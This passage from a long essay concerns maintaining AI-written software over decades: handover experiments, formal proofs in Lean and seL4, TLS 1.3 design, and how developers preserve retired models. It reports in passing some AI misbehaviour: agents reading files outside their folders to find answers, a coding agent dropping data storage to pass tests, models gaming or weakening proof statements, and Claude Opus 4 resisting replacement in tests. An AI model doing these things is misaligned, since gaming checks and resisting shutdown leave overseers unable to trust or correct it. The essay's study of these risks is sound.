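Lin also gave the finders the questions without a repository. They scored 97.2%, compared with 96.7% when they had the code, a difference well within the margin of error. Random guessing would have scored 25%. The high accuracy therefore can't show that the finders read anything from the repositories, and Lin calls this the main limitation of the question set.

In 11 of the control's 72 runs, the agents read files outside their own folders, and in three of those runs the files included answers. Lin excluded all 11 runs, which raised the score from 94.5%.

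The finders did so well without code because the specified choices were mostly conventional. A model trained on thousands of databases can pick the usual, sensible design out of four options. Lin looked separately at the ten questions that finders had answered least consistently without the code. The finders scored 91.8% on these from the questions alone and 95.3% with the repository. On matched runs the improvement was 3.8 points, but the 95% interval runs from −2.6 to +10.6, so the code may not have helped even on these questions.

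A later audit shows the guessing more clearly. Lin rechecked the 592 pairs of repository and question used for scoring and judged that in 195 of them the code did not clearly implement the specified choice. On those 195 pairs, the finders still picked the specified choice in 97.3% of their answers. Some of this is due to how the questions were written. For example, one correct option included a limit on memory use that almost no repository met, so a finder could reasonably choose it as the closest description. But a finder that reported only what it saw in the files should have picked the specified choice less often.

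A small follow-up gave the most encouraging result for intent recovery. Lin asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 eight of the ten harder questions without multiple-choice options, so they had to describe the design in their own words. They answered correctly 38 times out of 48 with the code and 13 times out of 48 without it. On the middleware question, they were right all six times with the code and never without it, although even without the code they had always picked the correct, conventional answer when it was listed as an option.

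So these models can work out a design from a repository when they have to. The follow-up covered one repository per program and had one grader, Lin, who could often tell from the citations whether an answer came from a model that had the code. Its questions were also about what the design was, and a model that can describe the order of the middleware may still not know why someone wanted that order.

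### When the conventional guess is wrong

Guessing from convention works as long as the earlier design was conventional. It probably fails where the designer departed from usual practice for a good reason, which is where a maintainer most needs help.

Suppose that in 2026 a model writes the pump control program for a town's waterworks. The program sends every stop command twice, one second apart, because one make of pump controller ignores the first message it receives after a long idle period. An engineer mentioned this during the session, but nobody recorded it in the code. In 2031 a successor tidies up the program and deletes the second command, because duplicate commands are a common programming mistake. All the tests pass, because the simulated controller in the test suite always responds to the first message. The next spring, a pump that has stood idle all winter starts up, ignores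 the single stop command and floods a tank.

The successor understood that the client wanted pumps to stop on command, but it misidentified the function of the second message. It could have found the correct function by testing a real controller after a long pause. Asking the successor how sure it was would not have helped much, since duplicate commands are usually mistakes.

The Build-and-Find questions could not catch this kind of error because their right answers were so often the usual design choices. Lin proposes that future question sets vary the specified choice among equally plausible designs, so that the right answer isn't always the most common one. A finder that relied on convention would then score badly.

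Different models' mistakes overlap, which weakens the precaution of asking several models and going with the majority. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a well-known 1986 experiment in which programmers independently wrote the same missile-defence program. The repeat used coding agents, which ran on models from several companies and wrote in three programming languages. The researchers ran the 48 programs that passed a first screening on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their faults had been independent. The researchers traced many of these shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

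Voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. A second opinion from another company's model is therefore worth having, but agreement between two models about an old design is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent experts. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often agree even when both are wrong, and that more accurate models do this more often. Better successors may make fewer wrong guesses about an old design, but the remaining errors could be harder to notice because every model makes them.

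A successor can also make confident guesses based on names in the code. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) describes a way to test for this by changing the names in a program without changing its behaviour. An owner could do the same by giving a function a neutral name. If the successor's account of the function changes, the original account came partly from the name.

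### How models judge code by other models

A successor might also misjudge old code because another model wrote it. Early evidence for this includes *Play Favorites* (2025), in which GPT and Claude models tended to give higher marks to text from their own families, although Llama and Mistral models did not.

For code, a preference of this kind may have more to do with presentation. *Style, Not Self* (2026) describes a blind test on short Python problems in which Claude Haiku preferred its own solution to DeepSeek's 75.2% of the time. But Gemini and DeepSeek, judging the same pairs, also preferred Claude's solution in about 64% of cases. DeepSeek, which writes tersely, was choosing Claude's code over its own. When only one of the two solutions contained a written description, Claude chose that one 84% of the time. Once the researchers made the styles uniform, they found no significant preference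 for a model's own work.

This is mostly good news for owners who change suppliers, but it suggests that a successor may undervalue old code with few comments. In the waterworks example, the second stop command would have been safer with a comment beside it, because the successor would have known why it was there and might also have assumed the code was written more carefully.

A successor that undervalues good code does damage when it can edit that code. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang and Zhang (2026) had one model write solutions to 116 programming problems and another review and revise them without running any tests. Claude Opus 4.7 raised the share of GPT-5.5's programs that worked from 71.6% to 89.7%. GPT-5.5 broke more of Claude's programs than it repaired, lowering the share that worked from 91.4% to 82.8%. When Claude reviewed its own programs, the share stayed the same.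 A weaker reviewer probably explains most of this. But newer models are not better at everything, and an owner who switches models to save money may get a successor that understands the old code less well than its author did.

### What repeated handover does to the rationale

The experiments so far involve a single handover, whereas the sixty-year life of a power plant could span 55 model generations. Suppose each generation passes on a fraction r of the design rationale it received, and loses the rest at random and independently of what earlier generations lost. After n handovers, the fraction left is

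rⁿ

| Kept at each handover | After 14 handovers | After 29 | After 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 98.6% | 97.1% | 94.6% |
| 99% | 86.9% | 74.7% | 57.5% |
| 95% | 48.8% | 22.6% | 6.0% |

If each handover preserves 99% of the reasons, a little over 57% survive 55 handovers. If each preserves 95%, only 6% survive. A reviewer who checked one handover at 95% would probably be satisfied, and the check would not show how much is lost over all 55.

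Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) measured such drift over shorter chains in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*. They had small models translate news items into another language and back a hundred times. In one item, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off the lorry and wrecked a car. In the final version, a small car received $50,000 in compensation after colliding with a rock. Tighter instructions and less random output reduced the distortion.

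Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, ran a more realistic test with documents from 52 professions. They used pairs of edits that should cancel out, such as splitting an account book by type of expense and then merging it again by date. Each edit used a new session. A perfect editor would return the original document after ten such pairs, so any difference was damage. The three best models then available, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had lost or corrupted about a quarter of the content.

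These losses slowed over time, which the formula does not predict. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 94.2% after the first pair of edits. At a constant rate, it would have fallen to 55% after ten pairs, but it scored 73.1%. Gemini would have fallen to 72% but scored 80.9%. Models may lose the fragile content first, leaving material they handle well. If rationale is lost in the same way, the table overstates the loss over 55 generations, at least for an owner who estimates r from the first handover.

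The kind of content that degrades matters more than the average loss. In tests by Laban and colleagues, 17 of 19 models handled Python code almost without loss, while prose degraded much more. A successor is therefore likely to receive nearly intact code with a degraded explanation.

A related study, *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), measured what coding agents leave out when they summarise their own work. During a long task, an agent eventually reaches the limit of how much text its model can take in. The software around the model then has it summarise the work so far, discards the rest and continues from the summary. Programmers call this *compaction*. The study gave agents three rules at the start of a task, including a ban on copying the original program. Although the instructions for the summary asked for constraints to be kept,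 the first summary left out an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Models differed widely, with Claude Opus 4.6 leaving out 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73.

In 44 real sessions between programmers and agents, Salle and colleagues also found that summaries dropped 6.2% of the statements about what to build, but 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. They suggest that a model writes down what it needs to continue, and that it can continue without knowing what it must not do. An agent can also rediscover a feature by reading the code, but the code usually doesn't show what is prohibited. "Do not remove the second stop command" is the kind of instruction that a summary would lose.

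### Going back to the original record

The rationale shrinks like this only if each generation works from its predecessor's version. Suppose instead that every generation reads the original session record and decision log. A reader who takes in 95% of the record misses 5%, but the missing reasons are still in the archive, where the next reader may find them. The 55th generation then starts from the same text as the first. If the archive keeps a fraction s of its contents from one generation to the next, generation n recovers

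r × sⁿ

With r at 95% and s at 99.9%, that gives about 90% after 55 generations, compared with 6% for the chain of summaries. Computers can copy files exactly and check the copies, so s can be much closer to 1 than r can. Models with shared blind spots might all miss the same 5%, but that loss would not grow.

Reading the original also helps because the reader already knows the question. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that an agent has to write its summary before the next query arrives, and that each later summary can only discard more. Whoever summarised the waterworks session in 2026 could not know that someone would ask about duplicate commands in 2031, but a successor with the full record could search it for "stop".

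The best evidence for keeping originals comes from agents that solve puzzles and keep notes on what they learn. Zhang, Lin and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same stream of solved puzzles under different rules for its notes, then tested it on puzzles (*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, 2026).

| How the agent kept its notes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrote existing notes after each puzzle | 43.2% |
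| Added new notes, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Added new notes, without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Kept the raw solutions and wrote no notes | 76.6% |

Rewriting the notes did the most harm, but old notes also distorted new ones when the agent could see them while writing. In another test, Zhang and colleagues used 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could already solve without notes. It still solved all of them after summarising the solutions together, but when it updated its notes after each puzzle, its accuracy fell to 52.6% within ten rounds. These notes were lessons for solving puzzles rather than reasons for a design, but the result still suggests a risk in letting each generation try to improve the design document it inherits.

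Evidence from actual handovers supports the same conclusion, though less strongly. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted a coding agent partway through 75 tasks and had another agent take over. Some successors received only the repository, while others also received the complete log or notes, written either as a free-form summary or in a structured form. Successors needed 57% to 59% fewer steps with the log than with the repository alone, and 20% to 46% fewer with either kind of notes. The log also raised the share of solved tasks by 6 to 15 percentage points, depending on the model. The notes usually helped less, and for two of the three models their effect on success could have been due to chance. All the models were fairly small, and the successors took over unfinished jobs rather than old, working programs.

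Saving the record may not help by itself, though. Salle and colleagues tried storing the agent's full history in a file before each summary and telling the agent where to find it. Task scores did not improve, and GPT-5.3-Codex did worse on one benchmark. These tasks rarely required anything that the agent could not find in its own files, so they were a weak test of how useful an archive is. But an agent also has to realise that it is missing something before it looks. An owner could require a successor to search the record, for example by having it quote the relevant passage, or state that there is none, before it deletes anything it considers redundant.

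Old records can also mislead. In the experiments in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), agents worked on projects whose instruction file no longer matched the code. In 20 of 80 runs, OpenAI's Codex rewrote working code to match the outdated file, and in 17 of those the project's original tests then failed. Claude Code never made such changes, and Codex stopped making them after the researchers added one sentence to make agents follow the code.

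Following that sentence would be a mistake if the code had accidentally lost a safeguard that the file still described. A successor needs a record of what changed and when to decide whether to trust the code or the file. The owner should keep the original text and append dated corrections, much as a team using Nygard's decision records keeps the old ones after replacing them.

An archive like this soon becomes too long to read in full. The logs that KC and Budathoki gave to successor models made the opening prompt about 87,000 characters long, compared with 10,000 for the structured notes, and each log covered only part of one task. Successors will need summaries to navigate decades of records. A summary does little harm if it links each statement to its source passage, and if each generation writes a new one from the original records instead of revising the last summary.

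## Proofs and protocols: auditing a design without its designer

Without a session record, a successor model often has to guess why an earlier model made a choice, but an auditor may still be able to show that the design is correct. The clearest case is a *computer-checked proof*, which is written so that a small trusted program can verify every step.

Many mathematicians and programmers write such proofs in Lean, a programming language that Leonardo de Moura created. A proof in Lean goes through four steps:

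1. Someone writes a formal statement, which is code that expresses exactly what the theorem claims.
2. A person or a model writes a proof, usually as a list of instructions such as "split into cases" or "apply this earlier theorem".
3. Lean expands the instructions into one complete argument in which every step follows a basic rule of logic.
4. A part of Lean called the kernel checks the argument and rejects it if any step fails.

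It doesn't matter if the author is careless, dishonest or retired, because a faulty argument should fail at step 4. Lean's kernel is small enough for a person to audit. Lean's developers (2026) also list independent kernels by other programmers, so an owner can check the same proof with several programs.

### What "checked in Lean" establishes

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an AI model, about 45% of them with some Lean code. The company soon withdrew three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error, the kind of mistake that Lean's kernel catches. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, explains what a reader must check before trusting the papers that have code.

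The formal statement has to match the theorem in the paper. Xena gives an example that fails:

`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. But Lean's natural numbers, ℕ, include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the line is false. Lean still accepts it as a statement, but nobody can prove it. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous. If the line also required n to be less than 3, no number would meet both conditions, and Lean would accept a very short proof that had nothing to do with Fermat's problem.

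An expert can spot the zero in one line, but some statements are much longer. The company Axiom recently produced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. In November, Xena had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of these definitions. The best evidence that the statement is correct is Axiom's proof, since a wrong list of groups would probably have made the statement false.

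Sometimes the code covers only part of the paper. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never said the code covered everything. Somebody also has to run the check. Xena's author ran out of memory trying to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and succeeded only after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores.

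The kernel can be wrong too. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. The "disproof" exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small example three days later, and the developers issued a fix within an hour of the report, according to their account as quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The independent kernel nanoda didn't have this bug, but Lean's release notes (2026) warn that a proof could exploit both this bug and a separate one in nanoda. Lean records another false proof that both kernels accepted.

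A proof can also bypass the checks in Lean's kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a short fake proof that used an optional shortcut, which takes the result of running compiled code as correct. Lean accepted the fake proof, but the command that lists a proof's assumptions showed an extra one.

Lean's guidance recommends different precautions for honest authors, who may make mistakes, and malicious ones, who try to mislead. A model trained to get its proofs accepted may behave like a malicious author even if nobody intended it to, so an owner would be wise to check AI-written proofs with the stricter precautions meant for malicious authors.

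Even a correct proof may not give its readers an explanation. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) have little doubt that OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, is correct, but they find the ordinary-language version mostly incomprehensible. They also describe a team that inherited AI-written Lean code for a theorem about packing spheres. The code passed the checker, but the team found that cleaning it up wasn't worth the trouble and threw it away.

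### seL4 and the price of changing proven code

Programmers can apply the same method to infrastructure by proving that a program does what its specification requires. The best-known example is seL4, a kernel, which is the innermost part of an operating system and controls what every other program may do. (This kind of kernel is unrelated to Lean's.) In 2009, a team in Sydney finished the first proof, using a proof system called Isabelle to show that seL4's C code follows an abstract specification, whatever requests other programs make. The proof relied on the compiler, the hardware and some hand-written machine-level code working correctly. Later proofs added security properties and covered the compiled program, which removed the need to trust the compiler.

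According to Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025), the original work covered 8,700 lines of C and took 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years. That is 23 lines of proof and half a day's work for each line of code. Kleppmann guesses that only a few hundred people in the world can write such proofs.

The team also had to repair the proof whenever it changed the kernel. In their 2009 account, Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported that a new command combining a few existing ones took a day to design and write, and less than a week to prove. Adding a new way for one program to reply to another changed less than 5% of the code, but verifying the kernel again took about a person-year because the change broke properties that proofs throughout the kernel relied on.

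Part of that person-year went to finding out what the change affected. Ordinary programs have such dependencies too, but a maintainer can change the code without discovering them, as the agent did when it repaired only part of parse_crontab. With a proof, the maintainer gets a list of the places where the old argument no longer works. The list doesn't explain why the designers wanted the proven properties, but it prevents anyone from breaking one unknowingly.

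In 2021 CSIRO, the Australian research agency that employed the researchers behind the seL4 proofs, disbanded the group. The seL4 Foundation, created the year before, and Proofcraft, a company founded by leaders of the verification work, have maintained the proofs. The proofs therefore survived a change of institution, though many of the same people were still involved.

### Code and proof by the same model

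AI has made it faster and less expensive to prove properties of software. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a programmer who built a decompression program in Lean and had AI models prove four properties of one of its central tables. The models took about 20 minutes and used a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription, but they had to change the code to make the proofs easier.

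The strongest 2026 example of software that a model both wrote and verified is probably lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, ran the project, and Claude Code did most of the work in about 660 sessions between February and April, according to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026). The main theorem covers all data under a gigabyte and every compression level:

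decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an independent test that supports the result. Its author removed the theorems and documentation from lean-zip so that a Claude agent wouldn't know the code was verified, then told the agent to attack it. The agent ran the program more than 105 million times on deliberately strange inputs and found no memory errors in the program's own code.

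It did find two bugs in places the proofs didn't cover. No theorems covered the part that opens ZIP archives, and a 156-byte file labeled as containing exabytes of data made it crash. The other was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program relies on when it runs. The proofs assumed that the runtime was correct.

Two larger projects proved properties of existing code. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports security proofs for 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). At Google DeepMind, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues verified parts of the software behind the messaging service Signal with 6.5 million lines of proof (*AlphaProof Code*, 2026). Each proof covers less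 than a headline would suggest, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) and its *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026).

| Software | Who wrote it | What the proof establishes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 in 2009 | People | The C code meets its specification | Compiler, hardware, start-up code |
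| lean-zip | Claude | Decompression restores the original data | Archive reader, Lean's runtime |
| 123 open-source libraries | Mostly people | No crashes at 239 entry points on inputs under 64 MB | Whether the output is right |
| Signal's library | Mostly people | Secrecy and authentication in one-to-one messaging | The rest of the library |

### De Moura's case for proof

De Moura (2026) argues in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that AI-written code should be verified by proof. People can't review code as fast as models produce it, and a model can learn to pass any fixed set of tests. He imagines a model rewriting a library for TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. The new version passes every test, but its running time depends slightly on the secret key, so an attacker who measures that time could learn something about the key. An attempt to prove that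 the running time doesn't depend on the key would fail, exposing the fault.

Under this scheme, the specification defines correct behaviour independently of the model that wrote the code, so nobody has to understand the model or trust its explanations. Anyone who wants to replace the code later can prove that the new version meets the same specification. De Moura also wants the checker to come from someone other than the AI's supplier, since a company that sold both would have a conflict of interest.

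De Moura also has an interest here, as he is chief architect of the organisation that develops Lean and a vice-president at Amazon's cloud company (Lorica, 2026, *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*). The evidence from lean-zip still supports a good part of the argument. But de Moura goes too far in writing that "a proof cannot be gamed". A false proof of a fixed statement is very hard to get past a good checker, but a program can satisfy a badly chosen statement without doing anything useful.

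### A sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose a company wants a program that puts a list of numbers in ascending order. It asks a model to prove this specification:

(1) For all positions i < j in the output, output[i] ≤ output[j].

The model writes a program that always returns an empty list. The program meets the specification for every input, because an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order. Lean accepts the proof, and the company loses its data when it runs the program.

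To rule this out, the company adds a second requirement:

(2) Every number occurs as many times in the output as in the input.

For the input 3, 1, 3, the empty list now fails, and so does the list 1, 3, because it contains only one 3. The only output that meets both requirements is 1, 3, 3. For plain numbers, this specification fully determines the result.

Then the company uses the method to sort payments by amount. If it owes two customers €50 each, either order of their payments meets the two requirements (adjusted to count payments instead of numbers). But the company has promised to pay equal claims in the order they arrived. An auditor who did not know about the promise could not tell from the code or the proof that the specification lacks a third requirement.

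Real agents exploit gaps like the first one. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, mentions a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and still passed the tests. Lean-zip's main theorem alone has a similar gap, because a program that returned its input unchanged when compressing and decompressing would satisfy it. The project also ran zlib's existing tests and proved other properties. A fuller answer is to prove that a program follows a published definition of the format, as Claude did for the zlib code in the Linux kernel.

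Auditors therefore review the specification instead of the code, which is usually much less work. The Signal proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions that people have to trust, compared with 6.5 million lines that Lean checks. But 26,000 lines is still three times the length of seL4's original C code, and its readers must understand what each line is for.

Auditors of a formally verified design can skip some of its specifications. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes AI agents verifying xv6, a small operating system, with a separate specification for each internal function. If two of these specifications conflict, the proof of the overall theorem fails, so a person mainly needs to understand that theorem. The agents also keep design notes and failed approaches in the repository, because the finished proof contains neither.

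*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) adds that a proof may cover only a model of the program. If an AI translates a program into Lean and proves the Lean version correct, the original may still behave differently. Both the Signal and the open-source projects avoided this problem by reasoning about the compiled machine code, although they still had to describe the processor accurately.

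A specification can contain arbitrary numbers, like the one-minute limit on OpenAI's build. De Moura explains that lean-zip's theorem has a gigabyte limit because the AI needed some limit for its method of proof and chose one that was large enough. The limit doesn't come from the zlib format or a customer's requirement, and de Moura says a human engineer would probably have removed it.

### Keeping an old proof checkable

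De Moura calls each verified component "a permanent public good", but the file that contains it needs upkeep, even if the mathematics is permanent. Proofs use Lean's commands and refer by name to theorems in shared libraries, and developers keep changing both. According to the documentation of Axle's *comparator*, a service that checks whether a proof matches a given statement, the tool supports only Lean 4.21.0, and code for other versions may fail.

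An owner can avoid rewriting the proof by keeping a copy of the old Lean and its libraries. But the old checker has known faults, such as the string bug behind the fake proof of Fermat's theorem, which affects all stable versions up to 4.33.1. The owner could instead update the proof for each new version. Models make this much less work than it was for the seL4 team, and the kernel will catch their mistakes as long as they can't alter the theorem. If a model can't repair a proof and quietly adds an assumption to the statement, every later check will succeed. The owner should therefore lock the statement and require a person to approve any change to it.

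### TLS 1.3 and its false version number

Proof works best when one owner controls the whole system. A *protocol* is a set of rules that lets independently built systems communicate, so someone else owns part of every connection. TLS 1.3, the 2018 version of the TLS protocol, has a feature that makes sense only when you consider those other systems.

When a browser connects to a website, its first message has a field for the protocol version. The number for TLS 1.3 is 0x0304, but the browser writes 0x0303, the number for TLS 1.2. It lists the versions it supports later in the message. A server that supports TLS 1.3 reads the list and ignores the field. Its reply also has the old number in the field and the real one elsewhere.

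The designers did this to accommodate equipment already in use. Under the old rules, a server that received a higher version number than it recognized was supposed to answer with the highest version it knew, but many servers refused the connection. Some firewalls and filtering devices between browser and server also failed when the reply contained a new number. In early 2017 Google switched on a draft of TLS 1.3 in its Chrome browser, but had to switch it off because a common brand of filtering device broke the connections. The final design disguises much of the opening exchange as TLS 1.2. It also allows for a message that has no function in TLS 1.3, which the receiver discards.

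Someone who had only the rules of TLS 1.3 would see a version field that always contains the wrong version. A successor model that corrected it would repeat the mistake of the one that deleted the waterworks' second stop command. The new browser and server would still pass every test together, but faulty equipment on real networks could block their connections. Security proofs wouldn't reveal this problem, because they usually assume that an attacker can block any message and so don't show that a connection will succeed. Only measurements on real networks can show when the faulty equipment is no longer in use and it is safe to remove the false number.

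### How internet standards keep reasons, and why that isn't enough

Fortunately, the TLS standard gives the reason next to the rule. It is one of the Requests for Comments (RFCs), the series in which internet engineers have published standards and related documents since 1969. Editors don't alter an RFC's content after publication. They list errors separately and link the RFC to any later one that changes or replaces it. The working groups that write the standards also keep public archives of their discussions, so a maintainer can trace a rule back to the argument that produced it, even if everyone involved has retired. Nygard's architecture decision records follow much the same principle, but few companies have kept such records for fifty years.

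The documents describe what people agreed to do, but running systems drift away from that. Martin Thomson and David Schinazi explain how in RFC 9413, *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (2023), written for the Internet Architecture Board. They criticize an old maxim of Jon Postel, an early editor of the RFC series, that a program should be strict in what it sends and liberal in what it accepts. If one program sends a slightly faulty message and others tolerate it, the developers of the first program never learn of the fault. Other developers then have to accept the same faulty message, and perhaps send it, for their programs to work with the first one. Eventually the fault becomes part of the protocol although no document mentions it, so a newcomer can follow the standard exactly and still fail to connect.

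Thomson and Schinazi recommend active maintenance instead. Programs should reject faulty messages clearly, developers should report faults to one another and fix them, and whoever maintains the standard should revise it when it turns out to be ambiguous. This requires people who can release fixes and who respond to reports from strangers. It is also hard for one company to start alone, because users tend to blame the program that refuses a connection rather than the one that sent the faulty message. Postel's advice may still be better for a device that nobody can update, but for protocols with active developers, Thomson and Schinazi's case seems stronger to me. TLS 1.3 had to present itself as TLS 1.2 partly because nobody had noticed the faulty equipment until a new version number appeared.

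Chrome now puts meaningless random values in places that the TLS standard reserves for future extensions, so that a firewall that wrongly rejects unknown values will fail while its manufacturer is still testing it. These values would look like a bug without RFC 8701 (2020), in which David Benjamin of Google described the method.

### Whether AI has designed a protocol

No AI model is known to have designed a widely deployed communication protocol. Models write programs that use protocols, and in the Signal project they proved that an existing protocol has the security properties its designers intended. Even the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI models to other software, was designed by engineers at Anthropic.

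The closest precedent dates from 2013, when Keith Winstein and Hari Balakrishnan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published Remy, a program that designs rules for how fast a computer should send data over a shared network. A person describes the expected network and the goal, such as high speed with little delay, and Remy searches for rules that do well in simulation. Its rules often beat those of human experts, but Winstein and Balakrishnan wrote that working out the purpose of the dozens of rules was a difficult job of reverse engineering.

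Remy's rules never came into wide use, so nobody has had to maintain them on a public network. A maintainer would at least have the description of the network and the goal, and could run the search again when conditions changed. But the new rules would have to share the network with computers still using the old ones, whose owners might not plan to update.

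## Keeping retired models so that they can be consulted

Remy is an ordinary program, so anyone who inherited a set of its rules could run the search again. The owner of a program written by an AI model would be in a similar position if somebody could still run that model. Anthropic has published the most about what it does with retired models, and most developers have published little.

### What Anthropic promised

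In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers models that it puts to significant internal use from that date on.

When Anthropic deprecates a model, it will also write a report on the model and store it with the weights. For this report, Anthropic interviews the model about its development, use and deployment, and records all the answers. It takes particular care to document any preferences the model has about how future models are developed and deployed, but it has not promised to act on them. In a trial of this process, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its coming retirement. It asked Anthropic to standardise the interviews and to give more support to users attached to a particular model, and Anthropic took steps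 on both.

Anthropic's reasons are the downsides of retirement listed in its schedule, which affect users, researchers, safety and possibly the models themselves. The safety concern comes from fictional test scenarios in which Claude Opus 4 argued against being replaced and misbehaved when it had no other way to prevent it. Anthropic therefore wants to make retirement less alarming to models. The interview covers the model's own history, not the programs it wrote for customers.

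The answers also seem to depend on who asks. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, quotes several people who had talked to Sonnet 3.6 at length and found its neutrality out of character. Some of them wanted outside interviewers because they thought Claude models were more guarded with Anthropic's staff. Mowshowitz doubts that the version these users met is any more real, since it was also responding to a context. Starlight (2026), writing for the research group Anima Labs in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, argues that older Claude models are strongly averse to retirement and that newer ones are less so, perhaps because they have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with their developer. If a model's attitude to its own retirement is this hard to determine, its account of an old engineering decision may be no more consistent.

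### Opus 3 and the models after it

Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes what followed. All paying users of the company's chat site can still use the model, and programmers can apply for access. In its interview, Opus 3 expressed interest in sharing its "musings" outside conversations with users, so Anthropic gave it a newsletter for weekly essays. Staff review the essays before posting them but don't edit them.

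Anthropic chose Opus 3 for continued access because many users and researchers were fond of its character, and did not commit to doing the same for every model. By the end of November 2026 it had retired seven more, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's schedule doesn't mention continued access for any of them, although the company hopes to make past models public again. It doesn't seem to have published interviews with these seven either. It had promised to preserve the interview reports but not to publish them, so the interviews may well have taken place.

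Storing a model is cheap. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on an ordinary hard disk. But to answer questions at a useful speed, it has to be loaded into the fast memory of several specialised chips. According to Mowshowitz, a company that keeps an old model in service pays to have such chips ready and to keep the model compatible with the company's changing systems. Slower and less reliable access would cost less, and might be good enough for a maintainer with a question about a fifteen-year-old program, who can probably wait a day for the answer.

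### OpenAI, Google and customers' own versions

OpenAI's retirement policy covers notice periods and replacements, but not what happens to the weights. In *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a post on the company's forum, a user asked it to publish a policy on this. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT during the release of GPT-5, restored it after some paying users objected, and retired it there in February 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). The company evidently still had the weights when it restored the model, but only a short time had passed since the withdrawal.

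Google's cloud documentation describes retired models as "permanently deactivated" and doesn't mention weights either. On its Gemini service, Google sends requests for some deprecated models to their successors. On 8 October 2026 it deprecated Gemini 3.7 Flash, which was eight weeks old, and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* records a 1 December announcement of similar routing for Gemini 4 Argon, which Google had released in October. This keeps customers' programs running, but it could mislead a maintainer who wants to question the model that designed something, because a newer model answers requests made under the old one's name.

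Customers can also lose models they have fine-tuned, meaning trained further on their own examples, such as a hospital's past reports. OpenAI shuts down a fine-tuned model along with its base model. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) counted six fine-tuned entries in the October shutdown list. From 6 January 2027, customers won't be able to repeat the training on a newer base model through OpenAI's self-service system, which will no longer offer fine-tuning.

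Google's customers have had similar trouble. In *Will discontinuation of Gemini 2.0 flash expire tuned model*, Cristobal found that a tuned model was due to expire on the same day as its base model. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, another customer found that one Google page gave a retirement date for the base model, while another said Google had announced none. Google's documentation also said tuned versions of its newer models could not do the batch processing this customer relied on.

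Once a developer has openly released a model's weights, as Google did with Gemma 4, it cannot withdraw them from people who have already downloaded them. An owner who wants to be sure of consulting the designer in twenty years could commission the work from an open-weight model and keep a copy. However, the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. Anthropic's Claude models are all closed. *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that Anthropic was the only major AI lab that had not signed a letter on open weights.

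| Source of the model | Promise to keep weights | Access after retirement | Fine-tuned versions |
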